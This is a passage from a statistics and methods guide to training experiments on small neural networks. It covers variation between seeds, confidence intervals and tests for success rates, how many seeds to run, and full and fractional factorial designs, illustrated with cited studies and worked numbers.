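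Loss also has a chance level. Spreading probability evenly over 100 labels gives a loss of ln 100 = 4.6, and over 1,600 labels it gives 7.4. A simple rule can do much better than uniform guessing. In the bursty prompts, for example, choosing either of the two most common labels without looking at the query gives 50% accuracy, because one of them is always correct.

### Equal steps, equal loss or the whole curve

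| Compare networks at | Question answered | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | Which is better after this much training? | They may be at different stages |
| Equal training loss | Do they solve the task the same way once they fit it equally well? | One may have trained for much longer |
| Best validation loss | Which is better under this stopping rule? | The rule may stop one before the ability appears |
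| Each network's ICL peak | How strong does the ability get? | The peak hides when it comes and how long it lasts |
| Every checkpoint | How does the ability rise and fall? | There is no single number to compare |

Training for an equal number of steps is a poor basis for comparing data conditions that change the speed of learning. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that longer sequences and larger vocabularies delay in-context learning. Repeating material speeds up learning on the training set but can cause overfitting. With heavy repetition, test accuracy sometimes began to rise only late in training. An early measurement could therefore miss both the delayed in-context learning and the late rise in test accuracy.

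A single network can be at different stages on different data. In an image experiment by Bryan Chan and colleagues, 20 characters were common and 1,603 were rare. Each rare character appeared about 200 times in 100,000 steps, while each common one appeared that often in about 200 steps. ICL developed and then faded on the rare characters but never appeared on the common ones. Plotting accuracy against both the number of exposures and the number of steps helps show whether two groups differ in more than timing.

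Comparing networks at the same training loss removes differences in training speed, but the loss doesn't show which strategy a network uses. In the image task, ICL and memorisation both produce a low loss, so equal-loss comparisons are useful for finding out whether two networks fit the data in different ways. They don't work well between models with different numbers of classes, because the same loss means more progress from a chance-level loss of 7.4 than from one of 4.6.

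Stopping at the best validation loss gives each condition its own training length. *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?* shows how much this can matter.

The experiments in that 2026 paper trained transformers to predict folk melodies, where copying an earlier phrase is useful. Without transposition, which adds copies of each melody in other keys, every network reached its best validation loss within 24 passes through the data. At the longest context, only one of three seeds had learned to copy well. With transposition, the networks took 95 to 178 passes to reach their best loss, and every seed learned to copy.

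Transposition may teach copying, or it may have helped mainly by delaying overfitting until copying had time to develop. The second explanation is plausible because, in the main set of runs at that context length, loss dropped sharply between passes 31 and 49, after the networks without transposition had reached their best loss. Testing both conditions at every checkpoint, including those after the best validation loss, would help to separate these explanations.

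Recording the whole curve is practical for toy models. Kapl and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50,000 steps, plus one at each power of two from step 64, which gives more detail early on, when abilities can appear quickly. A researcher can use such a curve to report the height of the peak, when it occurs, how fast the ability then declines and where it ends up. The highest of several hundred noisy measurements will usually overstate the true peak, so it is better to find the peak with one set of test prompts and measure its height with another.

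No finite run can show that an ability lasts forever. If ICL is still at its peak when training stops, the researcher can report that it had not declined by that step. The 2022 experiments supported the claim that ICL had not declined by 500,000 steps, and that claim remained true after the longer runs.

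## How many seeds to run and how to report them

Even a complete training curve describes only one run. With another seed, the same network may learn later, reach a lower peak or never acquire the ability. The number of seeds an experiment needs depends on how much runs vary and how small an effect the researcher wants to detect.

### What a seed changes

In a synthetic task, the seed may determine the data itself, as well as the initial weights and the order of the data. In the linear-map task of Baherwani and colleagues, each run draws its own set of input bits to combine, so the problem also changes from run to run.

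To vary these sources separately, a researcher can give each one its own random number generator and change one seed at a time. Researchers should also check which sources the seed setting controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed setting changed the initial weights but not the shuffling, so all three runs in each group saw the data in the same order. The reported spread therefore leaves out the effect of data order.

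*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the two main sources in language models of 300 million parameters, with five models per condition:

| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |
| Both | 0.0082 |

If the initial weights and data order acted independently, their variances would add and changing both would give a variance of 0.0105. The actual figure is lower, which suggests an interaction. Changing both gives *W* + *D* + *I*, where *W* is the variance due to the weights alone, *D* is the variance due to the data order alone and *I* is the variance due to their interaction. Changing only the weights gives *W* + *I*, and changing only the order gives *D* + *I*. Solving for *I* gives about 63% of the total. This estimate is rough because there were only five models per condition, but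 it implies that whether a set of initial weights does well or badly depends mostly on the data order it is paired with.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the initial weights and data order. The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning on a new task, accuracy on combinations of cities absent from the fine-tuning data ranged from 7% to 50%. They then combined the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of the same ten. A run's original accuracy did not predict the accuracy of its initial weights with other data orders, or of its data order with other initial weights.

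A small spread across seeds on data from the training distribution doesn't guarantee a small spread outside it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that initial weights and data order had about equal influence on behaviour outside the training distribution, while neither affected accuracy within it.

Hardware can also add variation, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. *The FID Lottery* (2026) retrained an image generator 24 times with every seed fixed and concluded that hardware variation was not the source of the spread between its runs. But some grokking outcomes do flip when the processor or thread count changes.

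### When runs either succeed or fail

A mean is a poor summary when runs fall into two groups. In the running example, if half of model B's seeds scored 90% on in-context learning and half scored 52%, the mean would be 71%, even though no run scored close to that.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports results for eight language models that differed only in initial weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the others ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The mean of all eight is about 23, which is worse than six of them.

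A report is more informative if it gives the success rate, the scores of the successful runs and every individual result. Researchers should set the cut-off for success before looking at the outcome of interest. *Through the Looking Glass* separated its runs by perplexity before measuring how easy the models were to interpret, because a broken model can look deceptively interpretable.

Comparing only the successful runs can introduce a confound. If a wide network succeeds with 90% of seeds and a narrow one with 20%, the narrow network's successes may come from unusually favourable seeds. Comparing the successful runs would then mix the effect of width with the effect of selecting for favourable seeds.

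One theoretical reason a seed can completely change the outcome is that it sets the initial weights, which can determine the circuit a network learns. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* analyses this in a simplified attention model where several circuits could solve the same task. Sharp boundaries separated the initial weights that led to different circuits, so two networks that start close together but on opposite sides of a boundary can learn different circuits.

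### How a smooth change can look like a jump

If larger networks succeed more often, a gradual rise in the success rate can look like a sudden new ability. In these invented results, a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 10%:

| Network size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% | 30% | 45% | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| Mean accuracy | 18% | 34% | 46% | 54% | 66% | 82% |
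| Most common accuracy | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The most common result jumps by 80 points between sizes 3 and 4, although the success rate rises by only 10. A researcher who trains one network of each size will also usually see a jump, at a size that depends partly on luck.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern by training hundreds of networks at each size. In one task, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They ran 200 seeds at each size, varying either the depth or the number of 64-dimensional heads. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the mean and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

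The one real discontinuity was between the smallest networks, which never generalised to longer numbers, and those with three layers (when depth varied) or two heads (when width varied), where some runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. The success rate passed half only in larger networks, so someone with a single run per size would probably have placed the minimum too high.

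Exact-match accuracy could have created the two clusters by itself, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. The researchers therefore also measured the largest loss on any token in each answer, which changes smoothly with the network's predictions, and the results still formed clusters.

The success rate can also fall as networks grow. On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as the network widened. Among runs with at least 50% accuracy, the mean kept improving, so the dip came from a lower success rate. The cause of that lower rate is less clear, because head count rose with width and the paper lists a single learning rate for the task, which may have suited some widths better than others.

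Zhao and colleagues saw similar clusters in language models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one near 0% accuracy and the other at or above chance. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or above. But the larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so size may not explain the whole difference. The copies also shared nearly all their pretrained weights, so they vary less than networks trained from scratch.

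### What is stable across Pythia runs

Few groups can afford to pretrain a language model many times. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed the initial weights and the data order. It also changed the training sequences themselves, because the software shuffled documents before joining them into sequences.

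Runs of the same size had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks, encoded similar amounts of linguistic information and usually went through the same phases of training at about the same time. The clear exceptions were two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, whose loss spiked and accuracy dropped.

Individual answers varied much more. The researchers compared runs using Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. It settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25%, two runs give the same answer on about 63% of questions (25% + 0.5 × 75%), so they can have the same accuracy while disagreeing on more than a third of the questions.

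Baherwani and colleagues used these runs to study when specific abilities appear. In one test, the prompt contains a string and then repeats it without its last token, which the model has to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Runs with different seeds learned it at different times, although larger models learned it earlier on average.

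The researchers attribute this variation to the initial weights, but the seeds also changed the data order. *PolyPythias* includes a few 160-million-parameter runs that vary only the initial weights or only the data order, which could help separate their effects. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used those runs to study a different question, how much each kind of text contributes during training, and found that data order may cause somewhat more variation than initial weights.

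### Success rates from a few seeds

Suppose an ability appears in all three runs of one condition and none of the three runs of another. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would produce so uneven a split. If the condition made no difference, the three successes could fall among the six runs in 20 equally likely ways. Two of those put all three in the same condition, so the two-sided *p*-value is 2/20 = 0.10. The same calculation for other results gives:

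| Successes in each condition | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 against 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 | 0.029 |
| 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 | 0.008 |
| 8 of 10 against 4 of 10 | 0.17 |

Three seeds per condition are too few to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, even if every seed succeeds in one condition and fails in the other. Ten per condition are still too few if the success rates are 80% and 40%.

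A run of failures doesn't show that success is impossible either. If the true success rate is *r*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a network fails to learn on all ten seeds, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%, so it might still learn on about a quarter of seeds. Bringing the bound below 10% takes 29 failures in a row.

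For any other result, a Wilson interval gives a range of plausible success rates. With an observed rate *p̂* in *n* runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| 70 of 100 | 60–78% |

The simpler formula, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives an interval of zero width for 0 of 10, even though ten failures don't rule out a nonzero success rate. The Wilson upper limit for that result is slightly higher than the earlier 26% because the interval is two-sided and approximate.

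These intervals are wide when there are only a few seeds. All ten Pythia runs at 160 million parameters learned the repetition task, but the true rate could still be as low as 72%. Because it used only three to six seeds per condition, *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) concludes that some small language models collapse during training but does not estimate how often.

### When one condition varies more than the other

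A change can affect the spread of results as well as their average. Babariya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, removed some of the skip connections that add each part's output to the residual stream. The models had 124 million parameters, and each condition used the same five seeds:

| Skip connections removed | Loss, mean ± standard deviation | Range |
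|---|---|---|
| None | 4.577 ± 0.012 | 4.560–4.592 |
| Around the MLPs | 6.037 ± 0.355 | 5.662–6.508 |
| Around attention | 7.569 ± 0.001 | 7.568–7.570 |

Babariya ran no formal test, but the summary figures are enough for one. The standard *t*-test assumes that both conditions have the same spread, while here one standard deviation is 355 times the other. Welch's version drops that assumption. For the two ablated conditions it gives

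*t* = (7.569 − 6.037) / √(0.355²/5 + 0.001²/5) = 1.532 / 0.159 ≈ 9.6.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from five runs, so the test has about 4 degrees of freedom instead of 8. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.09 to 1.97, compared with 1.17 to 1.90 assuming equal spread. A rank test, which uses only the order of the losses, gives *p* = 0.008, because every run in one condition had a lower loss than every run in the other. Removing the attention skips therefore did more harm in this experiment.

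Running several seeds within one experiment can miss variation between environments, as happened in this study. With 10 million parameters and the MLP skips removed, three runs originally averaged a loss of 1.60. A repetition on different hardware gave 2.29, 3.35 and 2.13, and a later set of eight seeds in a controlled environment gave 1.580 ± 0.003. Babariya reports all of these results and hasn't found the cause of the discrepancy. The ± 0.003 doesn't include the effect of whatever changed between environments.

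### Pairing runs by seed

If two conditions share a source of luck, comparing them seed by seed can cancel some of it. With a standard deviation *s* in each condition and a correlation ρ between paired runs, the standard error of the average difference over *n* pairs is

*s*√(2(1 − ρ)/*n*).

In the running example, *s* is 6 points. Eight unpaired runs per model give a standard error of 3 points. If pairing produced a correlation of 0.75, the standard error would be 1.5 points. Reaching 1.5 points without pairing would take 32 runs per model.

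Using the same seed numbers in two conditions doesn't guarantee that their results will be correlated, because networks of different sizes start from different weights and may also get their data in different orders. In Babariya's study, pairing the two ablated conditions can't help much, because one of them hardly varies across seeds, so there is almost no shared variation to cancel.

A paired test also needs enough pairs to produce a small *p*-value. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses a sign-flip test, which computes how often randomly reversing the sign of each paired difference would give a total at least as large in magnitude as the observed one. Five pairs have 32 sign patterns, so the smallest two-sided *p*-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. With six pairs, the smallest is 2/64 ≈ 0.031.

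*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) fixed its plan in advance and trained two architectures for a navigation task on the same 30 seeds. It separated variation between seeds from differences between test maps and from randomness in repeated evaluations. These need different remedies, because testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. For example, a model with 90% accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.9 points when tested on 1,000 prompts. If the standard deviation across seeds is 6 points, the combined standard deviation for one run is 6.07 points, and testing on 10,000 prompts lowers it only to 6.01.

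### A trend that vanished under new seeds

Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, show how confusing these two kinds of variation can produce a false trend. For a competition, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to pick the one true statement about an image out of three. They trained it on four amounts of data with seed 42, then repeated every size with three new seeds:

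| Training examples | Error, seed 42 | Mean error, three new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 3.97% |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.03% |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 4.07% |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 4.07% |

With seed 42, more data seemed to help up to 2,600 examples, but the averages over the new seeds barely changed as the dataset grew. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and the new seeds all used the same examples, so data selection can't explain why the new seeds disagreed with each other.

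The original improvement from 2,000 to 2,348 examples had looked statistically reliable because its 95% interval excluded zero. Hoque and Hossain calculated that interval by resampling the 1,000 test questions for two particular trained models, so it accounts only for the choice of questions and can't show whether retraining would give the same result.

The 2,600-example model had also been the best of the ten systems they submitted, so its low error was probably partly luck.

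The amount of data may still have a small effect. In the replication, going from 2,000 to 2,600 examples changed the error by −0.1, +0.5 and −0.1 points with the three new seeds. The 95% interval for the average change runs from about −0.8 to +1.0 points. This excludes the 1.4-point improvement seen with seed 42 but not a smaller one, as Hoque and Hossain acknowledge.

### Showing that a factor doesn't matter

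A non-significant difference may mean that two conditions are alike or that the experiment had too few seeds. An equivalence test can distinguish these cases. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference too small to matter. Two one-sided tests check whether the true difference is above minus the margin and below plus the margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between those two bounds.

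Boya and colleagues used this method, with runs paired by seed, to compare 10 and 32 heads. On sentiment classification, the average difference was 0.18 points in favour of 10 heads. An ordinary paired test gave *p* = 0.31, which by itself would have been inconclusive. But the reported statistics imply a 90% interval of about −0.13 to +0.49 points, well inside the study's one-point margin.

The result applies to everything that differed between the designs, including the 32-head network's extra attention weights.

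The result also depends on the training settings. On a second task, paraphrase detection, the 10-head network did better in an earlier version with weaker regularisation (*p* = 0.04). Boya and colleagues found that the 32-head network was overfitting more, and the difference disappeared once they chose settings under which both overfitted equally. They treat the earlier result as spurious. But the extra heads or weights could themselves cause the overfitting, so the two networks are equivalent only under the final settings.

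Showing that two methods are equivalent takes more runs than many papers use. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined a comparison with two runs per method. The average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was within the equivalence margin of 0.01. But given the variation between runs, the experiment had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method.

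### Choosing the number of seeds

The number of seeds should follow from the smallest effect worth detecting, Δ. For two unpaired conditions with the same standard deviation *s*, an 80% chance of detecting Δ at the usual 5% level requires about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/Δ)² ≈ 16 × (*s*/Δ)²

seeds per condition. Halving the effect quadruples the number. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) applies this formula to reinforcement learning, where runs in its measurements vary by about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per condition, and a 2-point gain takes about 100.

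A pilot can supply *s*. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests about ten seeds. An estimate from so few runs may be too low, so Knopov and Shvai recommend using an upper confidence bound instead. If ten pilot runs give a standard deviation of 6 points, an 80% upper bound is about 7.8:

| Smallest effect worth detecting | Seeds per condition, *s* = 6 | Seeds per condition, *s* = 7.8 |
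|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 6 | 10 |
| 5 points | 23 | 38 |
| 2 points | 142 | 237 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of seeds needed in small experiments, so it is sensible to add one or two when the answer is below about ten. For paired runs, the number of pairs needed is about 8 × (*s*_d/Δ)², where *s*_d is the standard deviation of the paired differences. An experiment that crosses several factors can also pool its noise estimate across all their combinations.

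When runs either succeed or fail, the number depends on the two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* ≈ 8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Distinguishing a 50% success rate from 80% takes about 36 seeds per condition, and somewhat more with Fisher's exact test. Distinguishing 50% from 60% takes nearly 400.

The researcher should fix the number of seeds before the main experiment, because adding seeds until a difference becomes significant produces too many false positives. If the first results show that the experiment was too small, they can serve as a pilot for a new one with fresh seeds. In one noisy setting, *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between a new method and its baselines with five seeds per method, but found one with fifteen. In simulations, the chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference was 33% with five seeds, 69% with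 ten and 84% with fifteen.

If running the required number of seeds is impractical, the same formula gives the smallest effect that *n* seeds per condition can reliably detect, about 4*s*/√*n*. With five seeds per condition and a standard deviation of 6 points, that is about 11 points. The researcher can then report that the experiment was unlikely to detect anything smaller.

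## Crossing several factors in one experiment

To find how much classes, width and heads each contribute to the 38-point gap between models A and B, researchers need to train networks at other combinations of these settings. A factorial experiment trains networks at every combination of the chosen levels.

Three factors at two levels make eight combinations, or cells. Write D for raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, W for raising the width from 64 to 128, and H for raising the head count from 4 to 8. These in-context learning scores are invented, and each stands for an average over many seeds:

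| | Width 64, 4 heads | Width 64, 8 heads | Width 128, 4 heads | Width 128, 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | 52 (model A) | 54 (H) | 53 (W) | 55 (WH) |
| 1,600 classes | 60 (D) | 88 (DH) | 62 (DW) | 90 (DWH, model B) |

### Main effects and interactions

A factor's main effect is the average change in the outcome when that factor moves from its low to its high level, over all settings of the others. Half of the cells are at each level, so each main effect uses all eight scores:

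- D: (60 + 62 + 88 + 90)/4 − (52 + 53 + 54 + 55)/4 = 75 − 53.5 = 21.5
- W: (53 + 62 + 55 + 90)/4 − (52 + 60 + 54 + 88)/4 = 65 − 63.5 = 1.5
- H: (54 + 88 + 55 + 90)/4 − (52 + 60 + 53 + 62)/4 = 71.75 − 56.75 = 15

Averaged over the two widths, the extra classes add 8.5 points with 4 heads and 34.5 with 8. By convention, the D×H interaction is half the difference, (34.5 − 8.5)/2 = 13. Halving makes it, like a main effect, the average of four cells minus the average of the other four. The D×W interaction is negligible at 0.5, and the W×H and three-way interactions are zero.

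With an interaction this large, the main effect of 21.5 points is a poor summary of the classes' effect, which is 8.5 points at one head count and 34.5 at the other. A report should give all three numbers.

### What changing one factor at a time misses

The usual alternative is to start from A and change one thing at a time. Changing the classes gives 8 points, the width 1 and the heads 2, for a total of 11 out of 38. The other 27 points appear only when the changes are combined.

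Many ablation tables work in the opposite direction, removing one ingredient at a time from the finished model. Starting from B, returning to 100 classes loses 35 points, returning to the smaller width loses 2, and returning to 4 heads loses 28. These losses add up to 65 points, well over the 38-point gap, because the points that need both classes and heads are counted twice. The measurements in either table would be accurate, but reading the rows as shares of the gap would be a mistake.

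Ronald Fisher made the case for factorial experiments in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), drawing on crop trials. Besides revealing interactions, crossing the factors shows how widely a result holds. Walker (1938), in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*, pointed out that a conclusion about one factor has a wider basis when the other factors vary than when they stay constant. In the invented data, more classes help at both widths and both head counts, which no number of runs at width 64 with 4 heads could have shown.

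Crossing can only separate factors that a researcher can set independently, and head dimension still varies across these eight cells. The 15-point effect of H is therefore the effect of dividing the same width into more, smaller heads, and the effect of W includes the effects of larger heads and extra parameters. If the number of training examples is fixed, the effect of D includes the effect of having fewer examples of each class. Setting the size of attention separately from the model's width would make head dimension a fourth factor and raise the number of cells to 16.

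### Running half of the cells

Suppose the researcher can afford only four cells and chooses D, W, H and DWH. The choice looks fair, since each factor is high in two cells and low in two. The width effect now comes out as

(53 + 90)/2 − (60 + 54)/2 = 71.5 − 57 = 14.5,

nearly ten times its true value. The signs show why. In this table, + means high and − means low, and the D×H column is the product of the D and H columns:

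| Cell | D | W | H | D×H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | + | − | − | − | 60 |
| W | − | + | − | + | 53 |
| H | − | − | + | − | 54 |
| DWH | + | + | + | + | 90 |

The W and D×H columns are identical, so the estimate for width is the sum of both effects, 1.5 + 13 = 14.5. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, call two effects that share a column aliases. Aliasing is confounding caused by the choice of runs, so adding seeds to each cell does not remove it. The other four cells would have been just as misleading, because they measure W minus D×H, which gives width an apparent effect of −11.5 points.

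Box and Hunter give a short method for finding every alias before training anything. In the chosen cells, the product of the D, W and H signs is always +. Writing I for a column of plus signs, this is the defining relation

I = DWH.

Any column multiplied by itself is I, so multiplying both sides of I = DWH by a factor gives that factor's alias. Multiplying by W gives W = DH, and likewise D = WH and H = DW. The four cells give estimated effects of 21.5 for D and 15.5 for H, which are nearly right only because the W×H and D×W interactions happen to be tiny. The width estimate is wrong, but there is no way to tell that from the four scores.

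### Resolution, and when a fraction is safe

The length of the shortest product in the defining relation, written in Roman numerals, is the design's resolution. It shows how serious the aliasing is:

| Half fraction | Resolution | Main effects are aliased with | Two-factor interactions are aliased with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 cells, three factors | III | Two-factor interactions | Main effects |
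| 8 of 16 cells, four factors | IV | Three-factor interactions | Each other |
| 16 of 32 cells, five factors | V | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions |

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used an eight-cell resolution IV design to test four additions to an AI agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. The additions were a document search, a page of notes, a validity checker that the agent could call while working, and a compulsory run of the same checker before the agent finished. They rejected one-at-a-time ablation because it would miss two additions that help only together. The document search lowered the average score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other three additions each changed it by no more than 0.011.

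That design can estimate each addition's effect separately from the interactions between pairs of additions, but it can't show whether the second use of the checker is redundant once the agent has the first. The interaction between the two uses is aliased with the interaction between the search and the notes, so only their sum can be estimated. That sum is 0.002, which could be two small effects or two larger ones that nearly cancel.

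Fractional designs rely on the aliased interactions being small. Box and Hunter argue that interactions among three or more factors are often negligible when the outcome changes smoothly, but they treat this as a working assumption to check as results come in. They also recommend fractional designs for screening many candidate factors when only a few are likely to matter. A 32-run design can cover sixteen factors, and if no more than three have any effect, it contains a complete factorial in those three, whichever they are.

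The four-cell example shows how screening works. If the researcher knew that width had no effect, alone or in combination with the other factors, the four scores would be a complete crossing of classes and heads: 53 with neither change, 60 with more classes, 54 with more heads and 90 with both. The 14.5 points would then be the D×H interaction. Only outside knowledge about width can determine whether the 14.5 points reflect that interaction or an effect of width.

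The smoothness assumption is doubtful for abilities that appear abruptly, which toy-model experiments often study. Suppose a skill needs all three changes, so accuracy is 90% in the DWH cell and 50% in the other seven. The full factorial then gives 10 points for every main effect and every interaction, so none is small enough to ignore. In the half fraction, each factor appears to add 20 points on its own. A researcher who suspects that a capability needs several ingredients at once should avoid resolution III designs and be wary of higher-resolution ones.

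### Five changes to a small language model

Sengupta used a resolution V fraction to find out whether five published improvements to language models still help when combined. The baseline has 51 million parameters, eight layers and a width of 512, and each network trained on about 300 million tokens of web text. Each switch bundles its main change with others (the H here stands for hybrid):

| Switch | Main change | What else changes |
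|---|---|---|
| G | A gate on the output of each attention layer | MLPs become narrower, from 1,408 hidden units to 1,240, to pay for the gate's parameters |
| M | Muon replaces AdamW for the hidden matrices | Peak learning rate rises from 0.002 to 0.016, and weight decay falls from 0.1 to 0.0125 |
| S | Extra normalisation of each attention or MLP output | The embeddings are normalised too |
| E | Mixture-of-experts MLPs in seven layers | Total parameters rise to 161 million, with about 52 million active per token |
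| H | Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer, replaces attention in six layers | The two remaining attention layers lose their position encoding |

The experiment measures the effects of these packages, so the gain from E, for instance, could come from routing tokens to different experts or from having three times as many parameters.

Sengupta trained the 16 combinations with an odd number of switches on, which gives the defining relation I = GMSEH, and ran each with two seeds. The outcome is loss in nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms, so negative values favour turning a switch on. The fifteen contrasts were:

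| Effect | Alias | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | GMSH | −0.0964 | −0.1001 | −0.0983 |
| M | GSEH | −0.0486 | −0.0526 | −0.0506 |
| H | GMSE | −0.0369 | −0.0361 | −0.0365 |
| S | GMEH | −0.0190 | −0.0198 | −0.0194 |
| G | MSEH | +0.0021 | +0.0015 | +0.0018 |
| S×E | GMH | −0.0124 | −0.0099 | −0.0111 |
| M×E | GSH | −0.0094 | −0.0090 | −0.0092 |
| G×E | MSH | −0.0073 | −0.0063 | −0.0068 |
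| G×S | MEH | −0.0063 | −0.0041 | −0.0052 |
| M×S | GEH | +0.0014 | −0.0021 | −0.0004 |
| E×H | GMS | +0.0012 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 |
| G×H | MSE | +0.0042 | −0.0018 | +0.0012 |
| S×H | GME | +0.0027 | +0.0033 | +0.0030 |
| G×M | SEH | +0.0108 | +0.0124 | +0.0116 |
| M×H | GSE | +0.0106 | +0.0139 | +0.0122 |

Sengupta used the repeated runs to estimate a margin of about ±0.0043 for the means, allowing for fifteen comparisons. Four main effects and six interactions fall outside it. The large gains are mostly additive, but the interactions matter for smaller refinements. If GSE is negligible, Muon lowers the loss by 0.063 without the hybrid layers and by 0.038 with them.

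Testing a change on a single baseline can be misleading, as the gate's results show. Adding only the gate to the model with every switch off lowered the loss by 0.019 at seed 0, but the gate made almost no difference when averaged over the 16 combinations. One possible reason is its interaction with Muon. If SEH is negligible, the gate lowered the loss by about 0.010 on average under AdamW and raised it by 0.013 under Muon.

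Two-factor interactions don't fully explain the discrepancy, however. With only main effects and pairs, the seed-0 contrasts predict that the gate alone should change the baseline's loss by

0.0021 − 0.0108 + 0.0063 + 0.0073 − 0.0042 = +0.0007.

The measured change was −0.019, so the prediction missed by 0.020 nats, about four times the typical noise between runs. The all-off baseline is outside the fraction, so this comparison independently tests the assumption that higher-order effects are negligible. An unlucky run could have contributed to the miss, because the baseline comparison used only one seed, but higher-order interactions probably exist. The 0.020 is their combined contribution at the baseline and could come from many tiny effects or from one as large as the benefit of extra normalisation. That makes it risky to attribute a contrast of 0.01 to a particular pair.

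The combination with all five switches on had the lowest loss of the 16 at both seeds. Sengupta didn't train the combination with only the gate off, and says the gate's average effect can't settle whether to leave it out, though that average might make a builder want to.

Before the final runs, Sengupta found that a faulty normalisation routine leaked the next token to the network at one width, making the loss impossibly low. The bug had not shown up in tests at smaller widths. Because a bug confined to some cells of a factorial design looks like an effect or an interaction, each configuration needs to be tested at full size.

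### Estimating noise without repeats

With one seed per combination, Sengupta's design has 16 scores and 16 quantities to estimate (the average and the 15 contrasts), so no scores are left over to measure noise. A common solution is Lenth's method, which estimates the noise from the contrasts themselves. Its main assumption is that most effects are inactive (Lenth, 2022, *Analysis and Graphics for Unreplicated Experiments*). If that holds, the typical contrast is pure noise.

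Applied to the seed-0 column, the method works as follows:

1. Ignore the signs and take the median of the fifteen contrasts, which is 0.0094. Multiply it by 1.5 to get 0.0141, because the median size of normally distributed noise is about two-thirds of its standard deviation.
2. Discard contrasts larger than 2.5 times this value, or 0.035. That removes E, M and H.
3. Take the median of the remaining twelve, 0.0068, and multiply by 1.5 again. The result, 0.0102, is the estimated standard error of a contrast.

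A contrast between two groups of eight runs has a standard error of half the standard deviation between runs, so Lenth's method implied run noise of about 0.020 nats. The second seed and extra runs of the H-only model gave a direct estimate of 0.0036 nats. Lenth's estimate was nearly six times too high because many of the contrasts treated as inactive contained real effects. With the wider margin from Lenth's method, only E, M and H stood out from zero. The repeats also revealed several interactions and the benefit of S.

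The method still suits a first screening experiment in which most factors probably do nothing. When a few ingredients have each already looked useful, running a second seed is more useful. The direct estimate assumes that all combinations are equally noisy and that their errors are independent, but combinations with the same seed shared their training data, so their errors could be correlated.

### Follow-up runs that separate aliased effects

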